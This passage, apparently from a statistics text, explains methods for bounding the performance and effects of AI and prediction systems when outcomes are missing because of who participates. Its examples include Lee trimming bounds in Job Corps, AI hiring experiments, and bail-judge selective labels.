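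Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of these became loans, and 2% of the loans defaulted within five months. The other applications had no repayment record because the bank refused them or the applicant declined the offer. The researchers built a simple credit score and measured its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise). The error was 0.143 among funded loans. If unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded traits, the error for all applicants was between 0.138 and 0.182.

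The error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes (0.169) than for those with above-median incomes (0.136). This gap could disappear among all applicants only if Γ were at least 1.69. Among Monedo's loan applicants in Spain, those rejected were probably about twice as likely to default as those accepted, but much of that difference presumably came from traits the lender had recorded, so a ratio of 1.69 after accounting for those traits would be large.

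The error figures are odd, though, because with a default rate of 2%, a score that predicted 2% for everyone would have a mean squared error of only about 0.02. Either the researchers' score greatly overstated many risks or their test data had a default rate far above 2%. The example is therefore better evidence of how the method works than of how fairly the bank could lend.

Older sensitivity models, such as statistician Paul Rosenbaum's, limit how strongly hidden traits can affect participation rather than the outcome. Rambachan and colleagues show how to convert those limits into limits on the outcome, which they consider easier to judge when the original choices were made by doctors, judges or borrowers. They also show how to base the limits on a substitute outcome available for everyone, such as whether a rejected applicant later defaulted on a credit card. Instead of guessing Γ, the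 evaluator then assumes that the substitute matches the real outcome equally often in both groups.

### An upper bound for medical prediction models

A developer with data from one hospital may want to know how badly a model could perform across the country. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) addresses the common case where the developer has only partial information about the wider population. For example, a census might give the joint distribution of age and income, but only averages and variances for other traits that affect who goes to that hospital.

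Their method multiplies the model's loss on each hospital patient, meaning the penalty for a poor prediction, by two weights. The first is the ordinary weight for the traits whose distribution is known, such as age and income. The second covers the remaining traits that affect selection, written u:

second weight = (highest share of such patients at any value of u) / (their share in the hospital data).

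"Such patients" have the same predictors and the same outcome, and both shares are among patients with the same age and income. The weight in effect assumes that everyone in the wider population has the value of u that makes this kind of patient most common. The developer picks that value separately for each kind of patient, so the weighted loss can exceed the true loss but, if the assumptions hold, can't fall below it.

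Suppose the branch without AI knows that the difficulty of a case affects who comes, and has no other information about the eligible population. Wrong advice is most common among complex cases, at 55%, so the upper bound on the error rate is 55%. The corresponding bound at the AI branch is 50%. These bounds are lower than the worst-case limits of 68% and 55%, but well above the true error rates of 32% and 27%. If the office also knew that 42.5% of eligible people have complex cases, it could calculate the exact rates by reweighting. The bound is meant for situations with several such traits, where the developer knows the average of each but not how they occur together.

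The developer must also work out which traits affect selection. The method searches for weights that make the hospital data match the known averages in the wider population, and keeps the traits that clearly contribute to those weights.

Liu and colleagues tested the bound on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme. They simulated selection according to traits such as income and insurance, trained models on the selected participants, and compared each bound with the model's true log loss on all participants. The bound was valid in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the next best method, ordinary reweighting. The bound exceeded the true loss by 0.06 on average, and by no more than 0.17 in 95% of tests. For comparison, a model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.69. In entirely artificial data, the bound was valid in 90% of tests.

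The comparison with reweighting is somewhat unfair because reweighting estimates the true loss rather than an upper limit, and an unbiased estimate falls below the truth about half the time. The researchers also chose prediction tasks in which selection noticeably worsened performance, so the results don't show how the bound behaves when selection does little harm.

They then tested the bound on real selection, treating MIMIC-IV, a database of more than 200,000 emergency patients at one American hospital, as the selected sample and All of Us as the wider population. For predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound came close to the true loss. For predicting deaths in hospital, they had no true loss to compare it with. All of Us is made up of volunteers, so the first two comparisons don't establish how the models would perform for all Americans.

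The bound's main weakness is that, like reweighting, it assumes the hospital data include every trait linking selection to the predictors and the outcome. If doctors admit patients because of symptoms that nobody records, the true loss can exceed the bound. The bound can also fail when the sample is small or selection is very strong. Because its weights are uneven, random error in the All of Us tests was about as large as in an evenly weighted sample one twenty-sixth the size.

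### Whether wide bounds are any use

Doubts about this kind of calculation are older than Manski's article. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a related worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran considered its results too large to be useful. When Manski presented early work on bounds in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski recalls the exchange in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018).

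The objection is partly right for the advice office. The manager must keep or remove the adviser, and knowing that its effect is between −53 and +47 points doesn't help with that choice. But an estimate of +5 points would be worse, because the manager would probably remove an adviser that works.

Manski's reply rests on the principle that the more an evaluator assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). An evaluator should start with the bounds that everyone must accept, then add assumptions one at a time and show how much each one narrows the range. People who disagree about the adviser can then see which assumption they disagree about. If only an implausible assumption leads to a clear conclusion, the evaluator should admit that the data can't answer the question.

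Manski also argues that people can make decisions without a single estimate. One rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose worst possible loss, compared with the better choice, is smallest. Keeping the adviser could raise the error rate by up to 47 points and removing it could raise the rate by up to 53, so the rule favours keeping it. This happens to be the right decision, but with two options the rule gives the same answer as assuming that half of all the missing advice would have been wrong, which would make the error rates 38% without AI and 35% with it. A manager who wouldn't accept that assumption has little reason to trust the rule.

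The bounds can also show how much it would help to collect more of the missing outcomes. If staff recover outcomes for another 10% of a branch's eligible people, for instance by following up absentees, that branch's range narrows by 10 points. If only 5% of outcomes were missing at each branch, the effect would lie within a range of 10 points, without any assumptions about the missing people.

Asking about fewer people can also narrow the range, as Lee's trimming bounds do by describing only always-participants. Manski is wary of such changes, and in the 2026 paper criticises economists who estimate effects only for people whose treatment depends on an instrument, likening them to a drunk who looks for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. The criticism would apply to the council if it used these bounds, because it needs a figure for everyone eligible, but not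 to a manager who asks only about the people who would have come anyway.

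## Lee's trimming bounds

The range can be much narrower for always-participants alone. Lee developed trimming bounds for the Job Corps trial. The method requires random assignment and monotonicity, but not an instrument or knowledge of why people stay away.

At the advice office, these two assumptions imply that 400 of the AI branch's 600 visitors are always-participants, as are all 400 visitors to the other branch. Staff don't know which 200 to leave out, so they try both extremes. They remove the 200 visitors with the worst results, a third of the total, then start again from all 600 and remove the 200 with the best results.

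The AI branch gave wrong advice to 150 visitors. If all 150 were drawn-in people, the error rate for always-participants is 0%. If none were, the rate is 150 of 400, or 37.5%. Subtracting the other branch's 20% error rate puts the adviser's effect on always-participants between −20 and +17.5 points. This range includes the true effect of −5 points and is 37.5 points wide, compared with 100 for the worst-case bounds on everyone eligible.

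In general, the share to trim is

p = [P(S = 1 | D = 1) − P(S = 1 | D = 0)] / P(S = 1 | D = 1),

where P(S = 1 | D = 1) is the participation rate with the system and P(S = 1 | D = 0) the rate without it. The bounds on the effect are

upper bound = (average with the system, after removing the lowest share p of outcomes) − (average without it)

lower bound = (average with the system, after removing the highest share p of outcomes) − (average without it).

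If the system lowers participation, the evaluator trims the group without it instead.

Lee proved that these bounds are sharp, meaning that the data and the two assumptions can't support a narrower range. Each end of the range corresponds to a way of dividing the visitors that fits the records. The method also works when the outcome has no known maximum. If the office studied the cost of each case, it would remove the 200 most expensive cases at the AI branch to calculate the low end, and the 200 cheapest instead to calculate the high end, using only the costs it had recorded. With a yes-or-no outcome, many visitors tie for best or worst, and staff can break the ties in any order.

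### Narrowing the range with recorded traits

The office can trim simple and complex cases separately if it records difficulty.

| Cases | Visitors without AI | Visitors with AI | Wrong advice with AI | Visitors to remove | Possible errors among always-participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 350 | 375 | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 to 37.5 |
| Complex | 50 | 225 | 112.5 | 175 | 0 to 50 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 150 | 200 | 12.5 to 87.5 |

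The error rate for always-participants with AI is now between 3.1% and 21.9%, and the adviser's effect is between −16.9 and +1.9 points. Recording one trait has halved the width of both ranges. The office still can't rule out that the adviser slightly raises the error rate, but it can rule out the 10-point increase that was consistent with its original totals.

Reweighting by difficulty gave exactly −5 points, but it assumes that difficulty explains the whole link between participation and wrong advice. Trimming doesn't. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from complex cases, where newcomers outnumber always-participants by 175 to 50, so the records are consistent with any error rate among always-participants in those cases.

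Lee showed that trimming within groups can't widen the true bounds, although very small groups make the estimates unreliable. The groups must be defined by traits that the AI adviser can't change.

### Job Corps

Job Corps takes people aged 16 to 24 from low-income households, most of whom live at one of its centres for about eight months while they study and train. In the 1990s, a lottery kept some eligible applicants out of the programme for three years. Four years after the lottery, about 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group had jobs. Lee therefore trimmed 6.8% of the wages in the programme group and found an effect on wages of between about −2% and +9%. The worst-case bounds on the effect, in log wages, ran from −0.75 to +0.80, a range 14 times as wide.

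The narrower range includes zero, but the training probably still raised people's skills. The programme group spent more time in education and training than the control group, equivalent to about 0.72 of a school year, and so had less time to gain work experience. If wages grow by 8% a year and the training taught nothing useful, the programme group should have earned almost 6% less. The lower bound of −2% rules out a loss that large. Lee's conclusion depends on these rough figures for wage growth and lost experience as well as on the trimming.

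The width of the bounds depends on the difference between the two participation rates, not on how many outcomes are missing. At week 90, about 54% of people had no wage, but Lee's range for the effect was only 4.2% to 4.3%. Employment was almost the same in the two groups, so there was almost nothing to trim.

That precision depends on monotonicity. Equal employment rates could mean that the programme changed nobody's employment, or that it helped some people into work and kept just as many out. In the second case, the workers in the two groups would be different people, and the range of 4.2% to 4.3% could be wrong. When participation rates are equal, Lee suggests comparing participants' recorded traits across the two groups. A clear difference would be evidence that the programme moved people in both directions. Similar traits are weaker evidence that it didn't, because the people it helped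 into work might resemble those it kept out in recorded traits but not in earning potential.

### Men and women who respond in opposite directions

A hiring experiment shows how easily an AI system can lead some people to take part and others to drop out. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job on American job sites. They invited all 726 people who sent a CV and basic details to answer five written interview questions. They told applicants, at random, that either AI software or a human hiring team would assess their answers, and kept everything else the same.

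Women were more likely to complete the application if they expected AI, and men were less likely. The last column of the table shows how far selection could shift a comparison of application scores. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, chosen for illustration.

| Applicants | Completed, human team | Completed, AI | Group to trim | Share to trim | Bounds on either side of the recorded difference |
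|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.6% | 69.4% | AI | 26% | 4.3 points |
| Men | 60.4% | 47.7% | Human team | 21% | 3.7 points |
| Everyone, if monotonicity held | 58.3% | 52.5% | Human team | 10% | 1.9 points |

The bounds follow from the shape of the normal curve. Removing the lowest share p of scores raises the average by

10 × φ(z) / (1 − p),

where z is the point with a share p of the standard normal curve below it. For women, p is 0.26 and the average rises by 4.3 points. Removing the highest scores lowers it by the same amount.

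An evaluator who ignored sex would see completion fall by about 6 points, which Avery and colleagues found statistically insignificant. They would then trim only a tenth of the human-team group and report bounds about half as wide as they should be. Trimming each sex separately and combining the results gives bounds of about 3.8 points on either side, because about a quarter of the always-participants are women.

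Even the separate bounds may be too narrow. In an analysis the experiment was not designed for, applicants from racial minorities were more likely to complete when they expected AI, and white applicants were less likely to. The effects of race and sex added up, so minority women had the largest rise and white men the largest fall. Some white women and some minority men may therefore have responded in the opposite direction to the average for their sex. Trimming within four groups would allow for this, but the experiment had only about 174 women, so some groups would be tiny.

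These bounds are based on the worst case for newcomers, but Avery and colleagues argue that applicant quality did not change. The AI tool scored every completed application, whatever the applicant had expected, and the scores did not differ systematically between the two groups. Qualifications such as education, experience and knowledge of programming languages did not differ systematically either, for men or for women. Human assessors who could not see applicants' names also rated men and women equally.

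The evidence on qualifications is the most useful, because applicants reported them before learning who would assess their answers. It is a version of the check that Lee suggests. Similar scores are harder to interpret because the announcement could have changed what people wrote. Suppose women average 50 in both groups, but a quarter of the women in the AI group were drawn in by AI and average 44. The other women in that group must then average about 52, so the announcement improved their answers by about 2 points without changing the overall average. The equal ratings for men and women reveal little about newcomers, who could be weaker or stronger than other women without creating a gap between the sexes.

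The experiment was also too small to settle the question. Its published completion rates imply that about 55 women were in the AI group and fewer than 40 of them completed the application. With a standard deviation of 10, chance alone could shift the difference between women's average scores by about 4 points in either direction. The evidence makes a large change in quality less likely, but it doesn't justify replacing the bounds with a single number.

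### When the direction depends on recorded traits

*Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) generalizes the method of trimming men and women separately. It replaces monotonicity with conditional monotonicity, which allows the system to raise participation among some kinds of people and lower it among others, but not to do both among people with the same recorded traits.

The evaluator first estimates how likely each kind of person is to take part with and without the system. For each kind, the evaluator then trims whichever group has the higher participation rate, the one with the system or the one without it. The evaluator then averages the results, weighting each kind of person by its number of always-participants, which is calculated from the lower of its two participation rates. As with double machine learning, the formula is designed so that small errors in the estimated rates have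 little effect on the result, which lets the evaluator use many more traits than Lee could.

Using more traits can also narrow the bounds. If the traits predicted wages perfectly, everyone with the same traits would earn the same, so it would not matter whom the evaluator removed. Semenova showed that the width of the bounds is proportional to the standard deviation of the unpredictable part of wages, if that part varies equally for everyone.

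In Job Corps, the direction of the programme's effect on employment seems to have varied. People couldn't hold a job while living at a centre, so at first the programme raised employment for almost nobody. By week 104 it raised employment for an estimated half of applicants, and by week 208 for three quarters. Between weeks 60 and 89, when the average effect was negative, applicants who had recently received welfare payments were more likely to work if they were in the programme group. Between weeks 153 and 186, when the average was positive, applicants arrested within the previous year were less likely to work if they were in it. A 2021 version of Semenova's paper states that monotonicity fails in Job Corps, while the 2023 revision calls it "unlikely to hold". The later wording seems safer, since the groups that went against the average differed between periods.

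The reanalysis of wages at week 90 produced several ranges.

| How the analysis used recorded traits | Range for the effect on wages | 95% confidence region |
|---|---|---|
| To decide whom to trim, but not how much | −2.7% to 11.1% | −5.8% to 14.2% |
| 28 traits that Lee had chosen | −0.5% to 9.1% | −5.4% to 13.5% |
| A few traits selected by software from 5,177 | 4.0% to 4.6% | 0.1% to 7.8% |
| 13 traits selected using other applicants' data | 4.1% to 4.3% | −2.3% to 10.1% |

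The usual summary is the third row, 4.0% to 4.6%, close to the 4.9% that Semenova obtained by repeating Lee's calculation. (Lee's own text gives 4.2% to 4.3%.) Semenova's range is narrow because recorded traits predict employment and wages well, whereas Lee's is narrow because overall employment barely differed between the groups. That similarity is weak evidence if the programme moved some people into work and others out of it.

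Only the third row's confidence region excludes an effect of zero, and that region relies on the assumption that only a few of the 5,177 traits matter for employment and wages. Semenova says this assumption may not be economically plausible. The reanalysis therefore supports Lee's estimate of about 4%, but leaves more doubt about whether the programme raised wages at week 90.

Semenova's method also helped with a lottery in Oregon that let low-income adults apply for Medicaid. Only about half of the people surveyed a year later replied, and lottery losers were slightly more likely to reply than winners. Winners were 3.9 percentage points more likely to report good health or better. Ordinary trimming gave a lower bound of −1.3 points, so the lottery might have done harm. Semenova's method gave a lower bound of +3.2, with a standard error of 1.7. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously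 Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* also aims to relax monotonicity and narrow the bounds, but uses a different machine-learning method, which averages many decision trees.

### A few exceptions can make the bounds wrong

Recorded traits rarely explain everyone's behaviour. Even if the AI adviser attracts most people, a few with the same recorded traits may stay away because they distrust software. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2024) gives an example in which a small number of such people makes the usual bounds exclude the true effect.

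In the example, 47.5% of people are always-participants, 30% are drawn in, 2.5% are driven out and 20% never take part. Outcomes average 2 for people who are drawn in and 0 for always-participants and people who are driven out, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 in each group. The treatment has no effect on anyone's outcome. Lee's bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46, so an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the treatment raises outcomes.

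The error comes from the share of treated participants the evaluator keeps. Half of the people take part without the treatment and 77.5% take part with it, so the evaluator assumes that 50/77.5, or 64.5%, of treated participants are always-participants. The true share is 47.5/77.5, or 61.3%. The evaluator therefore removes too few of the highest outcomes, which pushes the lower bound just above zero.

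Okamoto solves this by assuming that at least some share, such as 95%, of the people who take part without the treatment would also take part with it. The evaluator then trims more, and the bounds in the example become −0.04 to 1.53, which include zero. An evaluator unsure about the 95% can repeat the calculation with lower shares to see when the conclusion changes.

At the advice office, a share of 95% means that at least 380 of the 400 visitors to the branch without AI are always-participants. The always-participants' error rate with AI could then be as high as 150 of 380, or 39.5%, and the adviser's effect is between −20 and +19.5 points. This range is only slightly wider than before, but it relies on another of Okamoto's assumptions, that driven-out people have the same outcomes on average as always-participants. That assumption is false if the AI adviser mainly deters people with several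 debts. Without it, the office must also trim up to 20 visitors from the branch without AI, and the range widens to −21.1 to +23.7 points.

Evaluators can sometimes drop the monotonicity assumption. Lee describes a method by Zhang and Rubin that gives a finite range for any outcome when the two participation rates add to more than 100%, because some people must then take part under both arrangements. Among women in the hiring experiment, the rates of 51.6% and 69.4% add to 121%, so at least 21% are always-participants. But the bounds on their scores would extend about 21 points on either side of the recorded difference, compared with 4.3 under monotonicity. At the advice office, the rates add to exactly 100%, so there might be no always-participants.

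### Recorded interviews and larger changes in participation

Even if monotonicity holds, the bounds widen quickly when a system greatly changes who takes part. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three technology jobs and received 3,296 applications. They asked one randomly chosen group only to click a link if they were still interested, and 85% did. They invited a second group to a live online interview, which 68% attended. They asked the third and largest group to record answers to on-screen questions without an interviewer, and 40% did. The live interview therefore reduced continuation by 17 percentage points, and the recorded one by 45.

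Suppose the employer later gives the same test to everyone who continues, and the scores again follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Comparison | Shares who continued | Share to trim from the larger group | Bounds on either side of the recorded difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interview and live interview | 85% and 68% | 20% | 3.5 points |
| Live and recorded interview | 68% and 40% | 41% | 6.6 points |
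| No interview and recorded interview | 85% and 40% | 53% | 8.4 points |

In the last row, the evaluator has to discard more than half of the applicants who faced no interview. An 8-point difference in test scores, which most employers would consider large, could then come entirely from who dropped out. The figures for live interviews are also imprecise. That group had only 94 applicants, so chance alone could put the share to trim in the second row between about 32% and 48%.

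Monotonicity is most plausible in the last row, since nearly anyone willing to record an interview would presumably also click a link. It is less plausible for live versus recorded interviews, because someone who works shifts or looks after children might record answers late at night but be unable to attend at a fixed time.

To analyse all three groups together, an evaluator could use Lee and Liu's assumption for treatments with several versions. Under this assumption, one version is the least attractive to everyone, so anyone who takes part under it would take part under all the others. Here that version would be the recorded interview, and the always-participants would be the 40% who completed it. Lee and Liu also propose a weaker assumption, under which people who would take part under both of two versions count as always-participants. This could allow for the shift worker, but it widens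 the bounds further.

Applicants' documented qualifications do little to explain who dropped out. Among applicants with a college degree, 87% continued when there was no interview and 41% when there was a recorded one, about the same as among all applicants. The recorded interview therefore barely changed the share of graduates among those who stayed. Avery and colleagues found other signs that it deterred well-qualified people, so an employer can't assume that it mainly filters out weak candidates.

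Women and men were equally likely to click the link, but women were 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. Telling applicants that AI would assess the recording lowered completion by 3 points overall, a difference that could be due to chance. In the earlier experiment, however, the overall fall of about 6 points was the net result of much larger, opposite changes among men and women. Random reminders had no detectable effect on completion either, so they could not serve as an instrument here.

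Selection also limits the experiment's comparison of AI and human assessment. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 interviews, and the AI scores were at least twice as good at predicting applicants' careers a year later. Both sets of scores cover only people who completed an interview. The recruiters' scores might have been more useful among those who refused, for example if many of them were obviously strong or weak candidates, but there are no interviews to test this.

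### Whether always-participants are the right group

Critics can object that always-participants are a strange group to study because nobody can tell who they are. Staff therefore can't send them to the AI adviser and everyone else to a human.

Evaluators can still describe the group from the records of the branch without AI, because every visitor there belongs to it. In the hiring experiment, the same is true of women who completed the application for the human team and men who completed it for the AI software. An evaluator who reports bounds can also report the group's size, age or education, so that readers can judge how closely it resembles the people they care about.

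The more serious objection is that a decision may depend on people other than the always-participants. Lee accepts that the value of studying always-participants depends on the context. He considers it useful in Job Corps because it shows whether training raises the wages of people whose employment it did not affect. Lee also points out that these assumptions and data give information about the treatment's effect only for this group. Lee and Liu make a similar argument for treatments with several versions. These arguments don't help the council, which needs a figure for everyone eligible.

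The trimming does give some information about newcomers at the advice office. Since the AI branch made 150 errors in total,

400 × (always-participants' error rate) + 200 × (drawn-in people's error rate) = 150.

The newcomers' rate is 75% if the always-participants' rate is 0%, and 0% if the always-participants' rate is 37.5%. A supplier who argues that the adviser works very well for existing visitors must therefore accept that it gives newcomers a lot of wrong advice. If existing visitors' error rate fell to 5%, for instance, then 130 of the 200 newcomers (65%) got wrong advice.

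The effect on always-participants may hardly matter to an employer, who needs to know which people end up in the pool of candidates. In the experiment with written questions, women made up 22% of completed applications when applicants expected a human team and 29% when they expected AI, although this difference could be due to chance. A separate survey of 129 people in the American technology workforce suggests a reason. Women expected more bias against themselves from human assessors than from AI, while men expected no difference. An employer who wants more women to apply would learn more from these results than from bounds on the scores of people who would have applied either way.

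## Instruments that shift participation

Trimming can't give the council an error rate for all 1,000 eligible people. The council could instead deliberately change participation, for a reason unrelated to the quality of the advice, and measure how the recorded error rate changes. The reminder letters that made Heckman's model usable shift participation in this way, so economists call them an instrument.

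An instrument has to meet three conditions. First, it must change participation, which an evaluator can check by comparing participation rates. Second, it must be assigned as if at random, so that people who get a letter, for example, resemble those who don't. Third, it must affect the recorded outcome only by changing who takes part. Economists call this condition the exclusion restriction, and no data can fully confirm it.

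The AI adviser is not itself an instrument, even though a lottery assigns it and it raises participation, because it also changes the advice.

| Instrument | Why it may not be random | How else it could affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations and reminders | Staff write first to people they worry about | A letter that lists which papers to bring leads to better advice |
| Payments for taking part | The office offers them only in poor areas | People bring a trivial question to collect the money |
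| Opening sites at different times | The best-staffed sites open first | Staff at older sites have had more practice |
| Judges who differ in leniency | Some judges hear more serious cases | A judge also sets conditions that affect behaviour after release |

A lottery solves the problem in the second column but not the one in the third. Suppose the letters bring in so many people that staff start to rush, and errors among the 400 visitors who would have come anyway rise from 80 to 90. An evaluator would attribute the 10 extra errors to the newcomers.

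### People moved by the instrument

If the branch without AI sends no letters, it records 80 errors among 400 visitors. If it writes to all 1,000 eligible people, it records 180 errors among 600. The letters therefore bring in 200 people and 100 errors, so these people's error rate is 50%. Staff can't tell which visitors came because of a letter, but they can still work out how often the office got those visitors' cases wrong. In general,

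average outcome of people moved = (change in recorded outcomes per eligible person) / (change in participation rate).

This applies a result that the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist published in 1994. It requires monotonicity, this time for the letter instead of the AI adviser. Suppose the letter attracts 250 people whose error rate is 50%, but annoys 50 others, whose error rate is 10%, so that they stay away. The office gains a net 200 visitors and 120 errors, so the formula gives 60%, which is higher than the rate in either group.

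The same calculation works when everyone's outcome is recorded but people choose whether to use the AI system. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients at a therapy service, the 300 most motivated chose the chatbot, and 390 patients recovered. Suppose the service invites another 1,000 similar patients, chosen by lottery, to use the chatbot, and 600 do. If the chatbot has no effect, about 390 of the 1,000 will recover, however motivated its users are. If 420 recover, the invitation produced 30 more recoveries by moving 300 more people to the chatbot, an effect of 10 percentage points. Economists call this a local average treatment effect, since it applies only to people who used the chatbot because they were invited. It doesn't measure the effect on the 300 who would have used the chatbot anyway or the 400 who refused.

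A different instrument would bring in different people. A payment might attract those who are short of money, and a home visit those who can't travel. To combine results from different instruments, economists rank everyone eligible from most to least willing to take part, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let m(u) be the error rate of people at position u. If a share p of people take part, the number of errors per eligible person is the area under m(u) from 0 to p. The slope of that area as a function of p is m(p), the error rate of the people who are just willing to take part.

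Someone who stays away can't receive wrong advice, so m(u) is also the effect of a visit on the chance of receiving it. Economists call this curve the marginal treatment effect, usually citing James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil. An instrument that varies in strength, such as payments of £5, £10 and £20, could trace the curve in small steps. One letter gives only two averages, 20% over the first 40% of the line and 50% over the next 20%.

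### Extrapolating to full participation

The council's figure is the average over the whole line, and nobody in the last 40% ever comes to the branch. The true error rate at the branch without AI would be 32% at full participation, but continuing the recorded trend, the simplest way to fill the gap, gives 50%. The recorded rate is 20% when 40% of people take part and 30% when 60% do, so a straight line through these two rates rises by 5 points for every 10 points of participation.

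An error rate of 50% would mean 500 errors. The office has recorded 180, so the other 320 would have to occur among the remaining 400 people. Their error rate would then be 80%, but their true rate is 35%. The line overestimates errors because the letters attract people with unusually difficult cases, and the line is based on the assumption that people who stay away have even more difficult ones.

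Even without extrapolation, the letters narrow the worst-case bounds. The office now has outcomes for 600 people instead of 400, so the error rate for everyone lies between 18% and 58%, compared with 8% to 68% before.

A stronger instrument would help much more. Suppose the office also offers a payment to a third group, chosen by lottery, and 90% of them come. If the additional visitors have the same 35% error rate as all the people who otherwise stay away, the office records 285 errors among 900 visitors, or 31.7%. The bounds become 28.5% to 38.5%. A line through the error rates at 60% and 90% participation gives 32.2% at full participation, which is almost exactly right. Staff could also see that the three recorded rates, 20%, 30% and 31.7%, don't lie on a straight line.

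More participation doesn't always bring the recorded average closer to the truth. In the Norwegian lockdown survey, the average earnings of participants offered the largest payment were further from the true figure than those of participants offered no payment. An evaluator who followed that trend would have reached a less accurate estimate.

### Bail judges and selective labels

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Courts see outcomes only for released defendants, so these are the participants, and the judge's leniency shifts participation as the reminder letter does. If a court assigns judges almost at random, a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants, but the court sees outcomes for a larger share of the lenient judge's defendants.

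*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences in leniency between judges in a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with human judges without guessing any missing outcomes. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 180 of them miss a court date. The strict judge releases 800, and 150 of them miss one. The algorithm then picks the 100 defendants it rates riskiest among the 900 the lenient judge released. If 60 of those 100 missed a court date, jailing all 100 would have left 120 missed dates among 800 released defendants, 30 fewer than under the strict judge.

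Contraction can't assess an algorithm that releases more people than the most lenient judge, who releases 90% here. It also tests the algorithm combined with that judge, because the judge has already jailed 100 people.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to New York City. They used data on defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 to train an algorithm to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk that bail judges were supposed to consider under state law at the time. Among the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

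Judges might have known how risky these defendants were and released them anyway because they were reluctant to jail anyone. To test this, the researchers grouped judges by leniency, comparing only those who sat in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If judges ranked defendants as the algorithm did, all the additional defendants detained by the second group would have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did.

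The researchers then started with the defendants the most lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail. The table compares its choices with the average choices of the other four groups of judges.

| Compared with the most lenient judges | Increase in share jailed | Fall in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges' real decisions | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
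| Algorithm, for the same fall in failures | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, for the same increase in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

The most lenient judges might be unusually good at spotting risks that no database records, in which case their skill would be mistaken for the algorithm's. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on people whom the lenient judges had released, then using it to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. The predictions were about right, whereas they would have been too low if the lenient judges were better at screening out hidden risks.

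Replacing all of the judges' decisions is harder to evaluate, because the algorithm would release some people whom every judge might have jailed. To simulate this, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed, as reweighting does, that jailed defendants would have had the same outcomes as released ones with similar recorded traits. Under that assumption, the algorithm could cut failures to appear by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by 42% with no more failures to appear. In a worst case where everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear, 58% of the first gain and 44% of the second remained. Both simulations assume that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations, which many might not.

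A later study by Ashesh Rambachan also concludes that many New York judges make mistakes. In the study, at least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility, the standard economic model of rational choice, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### Racial gaps among defendants with equal risk

Contraction shows whether an algorithm makes fewer mistakes overall, but not whether it treats defendants of different races alike. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, ask whether an algorithm recommends releasing white defendants more often than Black defendants who have the same misconduct potential. A defendant has misconduct potential if they would miss a court date or be rearrested after release. Nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have done so.

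It turns out that the evaluator doesn't need to know it for any individual. For each race, let R be the share whom the algorithm recommends for release, M the share with misconduct potential, and B the share who have misconduct potential and whom the algorithm would release. Then

recommended release rate among those with misconduct potential = B / M

recommended release rate among those without it = (R − B) / (1 − M).

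The algorithm makes a recommendation for everyone, so R is known. Only M and B are unknown for each of the two races, which leaves four numbers to estimate. The overall racial gap is the average of the gaps among defendants with and without misconduct potential, weighted by each group's share of defendants.

A judge who released everyone would reveal all four numbers. New York has no such judge, so the researchers extrapolate from the 268 it has. For each race, they plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, fit a line or curve, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%, which gives M. They find B the same way, using the share of each judge's released defendants who committed misconduct and whom the algorithm would also have released.

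The data in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) cover 595,186 cases. Judges released 73% of defendants on average, so the distance to full participation is much shorter than at the advice office. The next table gives results for three kinds of fit. The local linear fit gives most weight to judges with release rates near 100%. The last row uses only released defendants, without correction.

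| Method | White defendants with misconduct potential | Black defendants with misconduct potential | Racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 8.6 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 8.0 points |
| Local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% | 7.9 points |
| No correction | 26.6% | 33.2% | 6.7 points |

The gaps for the first two fits come from Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), a longer version of the 2021 paper. The authors prefer the local linear fit. Under that fit, the algorithm recommends releasing white defendants about 8 points more often than Black defendants with equal misconduct potential, even though it doesn't use race as an input. The raw gap in its recommendations is 10.4 points, so differences in misconduct potential explain only about a quarter of it.

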